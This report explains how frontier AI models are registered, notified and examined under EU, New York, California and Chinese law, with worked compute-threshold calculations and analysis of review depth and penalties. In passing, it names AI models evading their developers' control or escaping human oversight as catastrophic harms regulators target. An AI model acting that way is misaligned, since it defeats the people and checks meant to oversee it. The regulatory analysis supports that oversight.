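# Registration and Licensing of Frontier AI: What Is Examined and How Decisions Are Challenged

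## Registers, notifications and licences: what each one permits

Governments use registration and licensing laws to keep track of the companies that build frontier AI models or, in the stronger versions, to decide whether those companies may go ahead. A frontier model is a highly capable general-purpose AI model trained with an exceptionally large amount of computation, such as the largest language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers to tell the European Commission about their largest models. California's frontier law came into force in January 2026. New York opened an online portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register there by 1 January 2027, when the state's law takes effect. China has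 a separate system of tests and filings for public AI services.

The American state laws concern rare and very large harms. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it. The definition excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, and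 falls in the value of shares. Much of what people fear from AI is therefore outside the definition, including biased hiring decisions and large numbers of small frauds, unless somebody can show that the frauds form one incident.

The EU's term, "systemic risk", is wider and vaguer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) repeat the AI Act's definition, which covers risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the harm must be able to spread at scale. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage.

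These definitions determine what a developer has to assess, but they have little effect on which developers the law covers. That depends mostly on the number of operations used to train a model and, in New York, partly on revenue. The law can therefore apply to a company whose model turns out to be harmless, and it can also miss a dangerous model.

### Who can say no

Statutes use "registration", "notification", "licence" and "certification" loosely. Whatever terms a statute uses, a reader can tell the forms apart by what the developer may do before the authority decides and whether the authority can refuse.

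Under a registration scheme, the developer files specified information and the authority adds the developer to an official list. The law may forbid the activity until the developer has filed, but the authority has little or no discretion to reject a complete filing. A notification scheme is less restrictive, because the developer tells the authority of a fact or an intention and carries on, and the deadline may fall after the event. Under a licensing scheme, the developer must wait for permission, which the authority may refuse, make subject to conditions or later withdraw on the merits. For example, the US Commerce Department can refuse to grant an export licence.

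A certificate records a finding, by an authority or a private body, that a product or organisation meets a stated standard. By itself it permits nothing, so it does not belong on the same scale as registers, notifications and licences. It becomes a licence in effect when another rule forbids the activity without it. In aviation, for example, an airline cannot put a new type of airliner into service until the aviation authority has certified the design. Where no such rule exists, a developer without a certificate loses only the advantage it would have brought with customers or insurers.

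Under this test, New York's law creates a registration system, although it is worded like a licensing requirement. Section 1428 prohibits large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current "disclosure statement" on file and have paid their share of the supervising office's costs. But the section gives the office no power to refuse a statement because it thinks the company's models are unsafe. The company files and pays, and the office publishes its name. The office has only a formal power to refuse. It prescribes the form and the information required, so it can presumably treat an incomplete filing as no filing. After notice and a hearing, it can also levy a civil penalty of $1,000 a day on a company that has not filed.

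The EU uses a notification scheme. *Article 52* of the AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, requires a developer whose model meets the condition for systemic risk to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. The article does not require the Commission's consent before the model is released. The Commission's one early decision is whether to accept a developer's argument that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer has further duties but can still lawfully sell the model. None of this rules out a power to restrict the model after release.

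The name of a scheme can be a poor guide to what it permits. The US Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions, counts a "registration" as a kind of licence, along with permits, certificates, approvals and charters (5 U.S.C. § 551(8)). The definition is broad because it gives holders certain protections when an agency moves to take a licence away. Registration in a future federal register of AI developers could therefore be a licence under that Act even if the agency running it had no power to refuse anyone. In New York, where the federal Act does not govern the state office, the legislation uses the terms "disclosure statement" and, in a clause about owners, "at the time of registration", but attaches both to a sentence that reads like a licensing requirement. The "open-source licence" that appears throughout the EU's guidance is a private grant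 of rights from a developer to whoever downloads the model, not a public permission.

### What the permission attaches to

A permission can apply to a company, a model, a service or a single training run. That choice determines what an examiner can look at, and it deserves more attention than it usually gets in arguments about whether AI should be "licensed".

An examiner reviewing a company can look at its ownership, finances, security practices and written procedures. New York's disclosure statement is a narrow example that identifies the developer, its owners and its contacts. One statement covers all of the company's frontier models, and the company renews it every two years, or sooner if ownership of a model or the reported information changes materially. Even if the office had the power to refuse, it could not judge from the filing whether a particular model was safe.

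A model is a more promising unit for examining capabilities, since an examiner can run tests on it. But it is hard to decide where one model stops and the next begins, because developers keep training a model after its release, compress it, merge it with others and issue new versions every few months. The European Commission defines a model broadly. It treats the large pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities from a mass of data, as the start of the model's life, and counts everything the same developer later does with the result as part of the same model. This definition suits the AI Act, which imposes a duty of continuous assessment. It would work badly for a one-off approval, because the version tested in spring might differ a good deal from the version on sale in autumn.

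New York also imposes a duty that applies to individual models, separate from the company's filing. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers must describe in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so they determine when a new report is due. The report doesn't need prior approval.

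China's system applies to the service, meaning the product the public uses. An examiner can therefore question the same product that users will talk to, with its filters and instructions in place. This suits a government concerned with what the public reads, but it is poorly suited to risks that arise inside the company. The same model may run a dozen services, and the developer may use it internally without filters for months before any of them launches.

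No general regime requires permission for a training run, though the idea is often discussed and the EU's notification requirement is a partial step towards it. Developers plan their computing well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts and to notify it then if the estimate is over the threshold. An examiner at that stage could assess the size of the run, the data, the security of the building and forecasts of the model's capabilities, but not the model's behaviour, because the model would not exist yet. The Commission already accepts forecast benchmark scores from developers who contest their classification. But permission for the run is the only kind that could stop a dangerous model from being made, and once a model exists, somebody can steal or misuse it even if its developer never releases it.

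Older regimes regulate several units at once instead of choosing one. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design, then the airworthiness of each individual aircraft, and then the airline that flies it. Each certificate rests on different evidence, and if one is lost, the others remain valid. The AI laws have similarly begun to require both company filings and reports about models, but the authority does not make a decision at any level.

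### Counting operations

The laws must apply before an examiner can find out which models are dangerous, so they use a number that developers know early, the count of operations used in training. An operation is a single arithmetical step, such as a multiplication or an addition. The AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so carries systemic risk, when its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The EU amended the Act in a package that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and the consolidated text of that date keeps the figure. New York's threshold is ten times higher, at more than 10²⁶ operations, and California uses the same computing and revenue thresholds, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act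 for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

For the common kind of language model the count is simple to estimate. The European Commission gives the formula

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the number of training operations, P is the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. The 6 comes from how training works. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training program works out how to correct the error. The formula holds for "dense" models, in which every parameter handles every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and putting the full number into the formula would overstate their training considerably.

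Take a dense model with 400 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁵

That is seven times the EU's threshold and a little under three-quarters of New York's. The run would pass the EU threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, about 14% of the way through, but the duty to notify arises earlier, once the developer knows from its plans that the run will cross it. The notification would give the figure to two significant digits and describe how the developer reached it.

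The Commission's other method multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. With the Commission's own values for Nvidia's H100 chip (a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation), 20,000 chips would need about 84 days for this run. An outsider who knows the size of a data centre and the length of a run can therefore roughly check a developer's claim, if their guess about utilisation is fair.

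Now suppose the same developer spends another 4 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. New York's definition expressly includes this stage, along with fine-tuning and other material modifications, so the total rises to 1.12 × 10²⁶ and passes New York's threshold. The EU also counts reinforcement learning, but the model was already far past the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. New York's law also covers anyone who has started to train a frontier model and "intends to use" that much computing power, so a developer who planned the second stage from the outset was a frontier developer on the first day of training.

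When a developer is close to a threshold, the method of counting computation can determine whether the law applies. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. New York's definition mentions no margin, and a 30% margin around the example developer's 1.12 × 10²⁶ operations runs from about 7.8 × 10²⁵ to about 1.5 × 10²⁶, which straddles the state's threshold. The rules also differ on what to count. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer must count the computation used to generate private synthetic data (training text that another model wrote), including any samples it discarded. It may leave out safety testing, failed experiments, the training of auxiliary models that only score the main model's answers, and the training of a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns. New York's definition covers the original training run and later modifications but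 does not mention synthetic data. If the developer in the example had skipped reinforcement learning and instead spent 3 × 10²⁵ operations on writing private training text, its total would be 1.02 × 10²⁶ with that text included and 7.2 × 10²⁵ without it. Whether New York's law covered the company would then depend on whether synthetic data counts, which the supervising office could settle through its power to make rules.

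The EU and New York also differ when a second company does the later training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. A third of 7.2 × 10²⁵ is 2.4 × 10²⁵, so a newcomer who added the 4 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning would take on those duties. New York's rule is less clear. Its definition of a frontier model adds the original run to the later work, which puts this model over the threshold, but its definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used", and the newcomer has used only 4 × 10²⁵. The more natural reading is that the newcomer is not a frontier developer. It would still want a lawyer's opinion, and the National Law Review advises that fine-tuning and material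 modifications need closer assessment.

The Commission calls training computation an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. It said so when it set a lower cutoff, 10²³ operations, as a rough test for whether a model is general-purpose at all. It defended the measure on the grounds that it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data into one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The measure is convenient, but a small model that has learned from the outputs of a much larger one may be far more capable than its own count suggests. EU law partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also amend the threshold itself. New York's definition has no such override. The state's office can recommend changes to the law in the yearly reports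 it must produce from 2028, but the legislature would have to act on them.

New York's second filter is revenue. Any frontier developer must publish basic transparency reports and report serious incidents. Only a large frontier developer, meaning one whose revenue together with its affiliates' exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year, must also publish a safety framework, send the office regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and register. The law's main penalty clause, which sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, covers only large developers.

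Revenue measures who can afford compliance, but has little to do with what a model can do. A start-up that raised several billion dollars and sold almost nothing last year could train a model well above 10²⁶ operations without having to join New York's register. A small laboratory inside a large conglomerate would have to register at once, because the law counts its affiliates' revenue. The EU's classification has no revenue test.

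### The regimes in December 2026

New York is in the table because its register is already taking entries, although the duties don't begin until 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which starts at about the same time and adds independent compliance audits. In the EU, the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, but providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

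| Regime | Unit | Trigger | Consent needed before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Model | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the Commission | No; the developer notifies |
| California, SB 53 | Developer, with reports on each model | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | No |
| China, filing of generative AI services | Service | Launch to the public of a service that could influence opinion | Yes, in practice |
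| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Developer, with reports on each model | More than 10²⁶ operations; registration only above $500 million in revenue | No, but a large developer must have filed |

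## Formal and substantive review, and New York's register

A developer can meet a filing requirement without anyone in government checking whether its claims are true. How much a register or a licence shows about safety depends on how the examiner reviews the filings.

### Five depths of review

Suppose a developer's safety framework, its published account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, contains a promise. The company will not release a model until its filters block 95% of requests for help with a biological weapon, as measured by the company's own test. An examiner could check that promise at five depths:

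1. Existence: the examiner confirms that the framework is on the developer's website.
2. Completeness: the examiner confirms that the framework covers every topic the law lists, in the right form and on time.
3. Adherence: the examiner finds out whether the developer ran the test and held the model back until it reached 95%.
4. Adequacy: the examiner judges whether blocking 95% of requests is enough.
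5. Reproduction: the examiner repeats the test on the model, or runs a better one.

Formal review goes no further than checking that a document is complete, so an official needs only the document and a list of what it should contain. To check whether the developer follows the document, an examiner needs evidence from outside it, such as test logs and dated records of who approved the release, and has to decide whether the developer's account is true.

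Checking adherence falls between formal and substantive review because the developer sets the standard. The filter in the example could meet its target and still provide poor protection, but an examiner who checks only adherence would not have to consider that. If each request had an independent 5% chance of getting through, somebody who reworded a request twenty times would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This figure is rough because real attempts aren't independent. A trick that works once tends to work again, and the developer may close the account after a few tries.

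An examiner can also skip a depth of review. For example, a laboratory can reproduce the 95% result without deciding whether 95% is acceptable, and a regulator can reject a plan as inadequate without testing the model.

### Chemicals and medicines

EU chemicals law separates the formal check from the substantive one by several months or years. Under the REACH regulation, a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency. Article 20 gives the agency three weeks in most cases to check that the registration file is complete, and expressly excludes assessing the quality or adequacy of the data. If the agency raises no objection in that time, the company can go ahead. Article 41 then allows the agency to open any file and check whether the data meet the legal requirements and whether the proposed safety measures are adequate.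 The law originally required it to check at least 5% of files in each tonnage band. A 2020 amendment raised the minimum to 20%, with deadlines at the end of 2023 for substances registered at 100 tonnes or more a year and the end of 2027 for the rest.

The agency has repeatedly found important data missing from files that had passed the completeness check. It picks many files because it already suspects a gap, so their failure rate does not represent files in general. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat a registration number as evidence of safety. Sampling made sense for chemicals because the agency holds tens of thousands of files. A register of large frontier developers will probably have no more than a couple of dozen entries, and an office with enough expert staff could examine them all.

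US medicines law requires both formal and substantive review before a new drug is sold. A company applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review (21 CFR 314.101). If it isn't, the agency refuses to file it, without deciding whether the drug works. If the agency files the application, its scientists examine the evidence, and its statisticians often rerun the company's analyses on the patient data. The agency must refuse approval if the tests don't show that the drug is safe, or if there is no substantial evidence that it works (21 U.S.C. 355(d)). A company that disputes a refusal to file can insist that the agency file the application "over protest" and review it anyway. A company that is refused approval has to answer or contest the scientific objections.

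Deciding whether an application is complete can require some judgement about its substance. The FDA can refuse to file an application that contains no adequate and well-controlled trial, and an official has to know what a good trial looks like to decide that. New York's law leaves similar room for judgement. Section 1421, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), requires a large frontier developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles ten topics, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, securing unreleased model weights and managing risks from its own internal use. An official could reasonably call a framework incomplete if it covered dangerous capabilities in one sentence. A detailed account of a weak method would be harder to fault, because the section sets no minimum standard for the method.

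### Section 1428, line by line

New York's register consists of disclosure statements and doesn't include these frameworks. Under section 1428, in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a statement must identify every name under which the company does business, the addresses of its principal place of business and of each office it has in New York State, and three contacts. The first contact receives inquiries from the supervising office and other government bodies.

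Private companies must disclose more about their owners than public ones. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately or closely held, the statement must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of the developer, or did so in the preceding five years. A beneficial owner is someone who has the benefit of the shares, even if they are held in another name. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more, so a company with no such owner lists nobody.

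Registered companies pay the cost of supervision in "pro rata shares", but the section doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ* reports that the state budgeted $10.4 million to carry out the law. If the state recovered that sum in one year from five companies in equal shares, each would owe $2.08 million. It could instead divide the cost in proportion to revenue.

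The renewal, due every two years, covers the same information, and the office leaves contact details out of its public list. The prescribed contents don't include a model's capabilities, test results or safeguards. The office could require these only under a general clause that lets it add to the information the statement must contain.

### Is it a licence?

Because the office can't refuse a complete filing on the merits, being on the register shows little about how careful a company is. A company that files a truthful statement and publishes a detailed framework would be properly registered even if the framework showed that it barely tests for biological risks. Another company that tests with great care but forgets to file would be breaking the law every day it operates.

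The office can't revoke a statement either. A statement lapses when it is due for renewal, and the company files again. The remedy for false information is a fine for each day the company fails to correct it. Section 102 of New York's State Administrative Procedure Act, like the federal statute, includes "registration" in its definition of a licence, so a registered company might claim the procedural protections the state gives to licence holders. But that wouldn't give the office grounds to reject a complete filing.

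The office could try to turn its right to decide what the statement contains into a power to refuse registration, for example by requiring an independent evaluator to certify that the company's safeguards are adequate. A developer that couldn't obtain the certificate couldn't complete its filing, so the register would work as a licence. A court would probably be sceptical, because the findings in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) describe the legislature's intent as creating "more transparency", and the legislature had already considered a substantive test and dropped it.

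That test was in the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, which forbade a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The text printed by the New York State Senate also required the developer to put a written safety and security protocol into effect before deployment. Hochul objected at the time that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and she agreed with the legislature on changes. The replacement, which she signed in March 2026, does not ban unreasonably risky deployment. Her objection was partly justified, since "unreasonable risk" leaves a developer guessing how much risk is allowed. But the legislature could have asked the office to define the term instead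 of removing the test.

In section 1428, "assessed" refers to billing large frontier developers. Readers of the governor's release on the December agreement may have thought the new office would evaluate them, because the release, carried in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, said the office "will assess large frontier developers".

### What a breach costs

The penalty for operating without a current statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a full year. That is 0.073% of the $500 million revenue threshold, and 0.00073% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion. The office can also charge an amount equal to any unpaid share of its costs, so a company can't avoid paying its share by not registering.

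The sum is too small to deter a large company that had decided not to register. Other pressures are probably stronger, since a company's absence from the public list would be conspicuous and the Act leaves remedies under other laws intact. New York's Executive Law, for example, allows the Attorney General to ask a court to stop a business from persistently breaking the law. The state has said it may take enforcement action against companies that fail to register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how, according to The Paypers.

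A company could also dispute the Act's wording at the hearing required before a penalty. The ban covers large frontier developers and their "frontier models", but the penalty clause refers to a person who operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act doesn't define. The term most obviously means a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer.

The Attorney General's penalties are larger, at up to $1 million and then $3 million depending on severity. A company could stay unregistered for 1,000 days before its daily fines reached $1 million. The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) lists four failures by a large frontier developer that the penalties cover: failing to publish or transmit a compliant document, making a false or misleading statement that section 1421 forbids, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with its own framework. The Attorney General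 might argue that a missing disclosure statement is an untransmitted document. The higher penalties could then apply too, because the daily fine is expressly additional to any other penalty under the Act. National Law Review treats the daily fine and the Attorney General's penalties as distinct enforcement provisions.

The state's power to check therefore differs from one document to the next:

| Document | Where it goes | What the state can act on |
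|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | The office | Missing or false information about the company |
| Safety framework | The developer's website | Missing content, false statements, and failure to follow it |
| Transparency report on a model | The developer's website | Missing content and false statements |
| Summary of risks from internal use | The office, in confidence | Failure to send it, and false statements |
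| Critical safety incident report | The office | Failure to report, and false statements |

New York's Attorney General can penalise a company that fails to follow its own framework. The ban on false statements can also let the state challenge, to some extent, whether a company's safeguards are adequate. If a developer publicly claims that its safeguards reduce the risk of a biological attack to a negligible level, and the Attorney General shows that they don't, the case is partly about adequacy. The developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances, which is easier to meet than a requirement that the statement be true.

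The penalties don't apply to a developer that releases a dangerous model, describes the danger accurately and follows its own lax framework, though the developer might be liable under other law, such as negligence. A stricter framework increases a developer's exposure to penalties, because each specific promise is one it could break. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer "we consider the results of our tests" to a promise about 95% of requests. However, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a retreat from an earlier promise will at least be visible.

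*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for regulating a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The argument is strongest for developers that have already made demanding commitments, because the law turns those commitments into enforceable duties, and weaker for developers that have promised little.

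Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, ASSET, on 17 November 2026. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that the unit will lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act and provide technical expertise for other investigations. Her office has also encouraged employees of AI companies to file complaints. These complaints may matter more than the filings, because a breach of a framework usually happens inside the company, and the Act gives the state no express right to inspect a laboratory or interview its staff.

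### DIGIT and the Binghamton centre

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) runs the register. It is part of the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. According to the radio station WRFA, DIGIT's first full-time hire was Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act. WRFA also reported that more full-time staff would follow and that department employees with experience in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law.

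Neither The Paypers nor Infobae, in reporting that the registration portal had opened, named any company that had already registered.

DIGIT will learn more from the confidential filings than from the register. Every three months, large developers normally send it a summary of their own assessments of the risks from internal use. According to National Law Review, the department's guidance makes these summaries due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. The Act doesn't require developers to attach the evidence behind them. The law requires DIGIT to review the reports developers send after an incident, but not the summaries or the frameworks.

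The Act doesn't even require a developer to send DIGIT its framework. The developer publishes it online, with any redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the unredacted text for five years, but the Act doesn't expressly allow DIGIT to read it. Under section 1429, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), DIGIT may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, expressly including a requirement that developers send it their frameworks. DIGIT could plausibly use this power to ask for test results, or for an account of what a company changed after an incident. That would give its staff material for judging adequacy but no power to act on an unfavourable judgement, since the section authorises demands for information and sets no standard of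 safety.

DIGIT will review developers' frameworks with outside scientists at the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, according to The Paypers. The centre has $30 million from donors led by Tom Secunda and $25 million from the state, according to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026). More than 80 scientists will contribute, using computers from Empire AI, a $500 million public-private partnership, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* reported that they will examine whether AI systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them and whether they produce dangerous results.

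This is the only part of New York's system that could approach reproduction. If a developer claimed that its released model refuses a certain kind of request, the centre could send the model thousands of such requests and count the refusals. According to Engadget, though, the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. Testing the public product, with its filters on, would reveal little about a model that the company is still using internally, or about what a thief could do with a stolen copy. The centre also has no vote on whether a company may register. Its findings would have legal effect only indirectly, for example if the Attorney General used them as evidence that a published claim was false.

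A bill in the legislature would go further than either arrangement. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who had also introduced the March law, introduced Senate Bill 10456 in May 2026, again under the title *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026). As introduced, it would require DIGIT to consult academics, the Attorney General, civil society and developers, and then adopt minimum standards for frameworks by 1 July 2028 "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". DIGIT would review the standards every year. A developer could then break the law by publishing a complete and honest framework that was too weak, so the state would be reviewing whether frameworks are adequate for the first time. But the standards would apply to frameworks, not to particular models, and the bill as introduced contains no power to refuse or cancel a registration.

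### California without a register

Much of New York's system can work without section 1428, as California's SB 53 shows. The two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In both, the Attorney General can seek penalties, which California caps at $1 million per violation. California developers must report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, compared with 72 hours in New York. But California doesn't require a disclosure statement, so a company can comply without telling the state who owns it.

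Developers therefore publish much the same account of their safeguards in California and New York, and the two states have much the same ability to punish a false one. California may even be more likely to discover that a company has broken its framework, because SB 53 protects whistleblowers at the companies it covers and the RAISE Act does not.

New York's register will let DIGIT know which companies accept that the law covers them, who owns the private ones and whom to call after an incident. It will also provide money to pay DIGIT's staff. Because the list is public, a journalist or a competitor can notice that a company is missing. But the list won't reveal a developer that nobody suspects of having crossed the thresholds, since companies measure their own computing power and revenue to determine whether they must file.

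## Notification followed by examination: the European Union

The EU also relies on developers to count their own training operations and notify the regulator, but there the notification can lead to an examination. Once a model is in the systemic-risk class, the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models within the European Commission, can demand the developer's test records, run its own tests and judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The developer does not need the office's approval to release the model.

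### Entering the systemic-risk class

The legal test for the class, set out in Article 51, is whether a model has "high impact capabilities". gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024) reproduces the definition, which covers capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The count of 10²⁵ operations only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities.

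The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission weighs, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The Commission can designate a model in the same way if it discovers that the developer should have notified it and didn't.

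A developer that wants to contest the presumption must send its arguments with the notification. Under Article 52, it must show that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics", and the European Commission must reject arguments that lack enough support. The article sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and doesn't suspend the developer's duties in the meantime. A developer that wins must still keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, like every other provider of a general-purpose model.

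### What a rebuttal would have to show

Suppose a company plans a dense model with 90 billion parameters and 25 trillion tokens of training data, intended for translating and summarising legal documents. Its training would take

6 × (9 × 10¹⁰) × (2.5 × 10¹³) = 1.35 × 10²⁵ operations

which is about a third over the threshold. The company notifies the Commission and argues that its model is well behind the leading ones.

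Because the definition compares a model with the most advanced models, the best evidence would be both models' results on the same tests. Suppose the company uses 200 hacking tasks, and the leading model solves 71% of them while the company's model solves 18%. The margin of error on the lower score is about five percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap. If the company's model had solved 66%, the margin of error on the difference would be about nine points. The company then couldn't show that its model was behind, and it should lose.

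The company would need evidence on each of the main harms, not just hacking, since a model that is poor at hacking can still be good at biology. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the main harms that developers of the most advanced models must address: hacking; incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials; AI that escapes human control; harmful attempts to manipulate people; and threats to fundamental rights.

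The Commission should also ask how hard the company tried to get a good score. Models usually do better when testers give them software tools, several attempts and some extra training on the task, and a company that hopes for a low score has a reason to leave these out. Full logs of the test runs would show officials whether it left them out. A company that hasn't finished training its model can send forecasts instead, but a forecast that a model will be weak deserves less weight than a measurement.

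Filters and refusals would be poor evidence, because a company that won by citing its filters would no longer have to mitigate systemic risks and could then remove them. A small customer base is also weak evidence, because it could grow tenfold without any further training of the model.

The comparison changes as the leading models improve, so a company that loses in January might have a good case by December. Under Article 52, a developer can request reassessment no earlier than six months after the Commission designates its model, and again six months after a refusal. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. But the article gives this right only to developers whose models the Commission designated by its own decision. The company in the example entered the class through the presumption and then lost its argument, so as the article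 is worded, it has no such right. It could still write to the Commission or go to the EU courts.

The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. A model is listed because it is highly capable or because its developer failed to prove otherwise. Listing does not depend on how well the developer manages the risks.

### What the AI Office receives before release

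Article 55 sets extra duties for developers of models in the class. The developer must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its hardware adequately secure. The tests must include adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) notes that the developer must do this testing before first putting the model on the market and may use its own staff or outsiders.

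The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these broad duties into more specific commitments. Signing is voluntary. The news site Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. A developer that signs the safety and security chapter must give the AI Office two documents.

The safety and security framework describes how the developer handles risk across all its models, including the levels of risk it will accept and who is responsible for each decision. Under the Code, a new signatory must complete the framework within four weeks of its notification and at least two weeks before it releases the model. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five working days of completion, so it may have only about a week to read the document before the release.

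New York's office receives nothing comparable to the model report, which describes a single model and its evaluations, gives the developer's reasons for concluding that the remaining risk is acceptable, and attaches the reports of any outside evaluators. It also includes a few randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that an official can see what a "pass" looked like. If the developer in the earlier example relied on a filter that blocks 95% of requests for help with a biological weapon, it would have to explain in the report why 95% was enough.

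The developer must give the AI Office the model report by the time it puts the model on the market. The office can accept a short interim report and allow up to 15 more working days for the full one, so it may not receive the complete safety argument until three weeks after the public has started using the model. Neither the Act nor the Code requires the developer to wait for the office's view before release, and a lack of response from the office doesn't count as approval.

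Signing the Code does not prove that a developer complies with the Act. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the package of amendments that took effect in July, says that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. Developers may still rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate. A developer that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets the same duties.

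### Demanding records and testing the model

*Article 91* in the European Commission's online text allows the Commission to ask a provider for the documents the Act requires it to keep and any other information needed to assess its compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider may answer through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they send. The AI Office could use this power to check whether a provider had followed its own framework, by asking for test logs and the dated record of who approved a release.

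*Article 92* in the same European Commission text allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, after consulting the board of member-state representatives. It can do so if the answers to an information request aren't enough to assess compliance. It can also do so to investigate the systemic risks of a model in the class, even if it doesn't suspect a breach. In either case the Commission may appoint independent experts.

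The words "source code" in Article 92 left it unclear how much access a developer would have to give. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, defines that access broadly. The Commission can require access to the model's weights (the parameters set in training), to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and to its internal state while it runs, which examiners may inspect and modify. It can ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have. It may also set a minimum speed, so that a developer can't comply by offering a connection too slow for testing.

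It can also order the developer to switch off any logging that would track what the examiners do. A developer that could see the test questions could train the next version of its model to answer them well.

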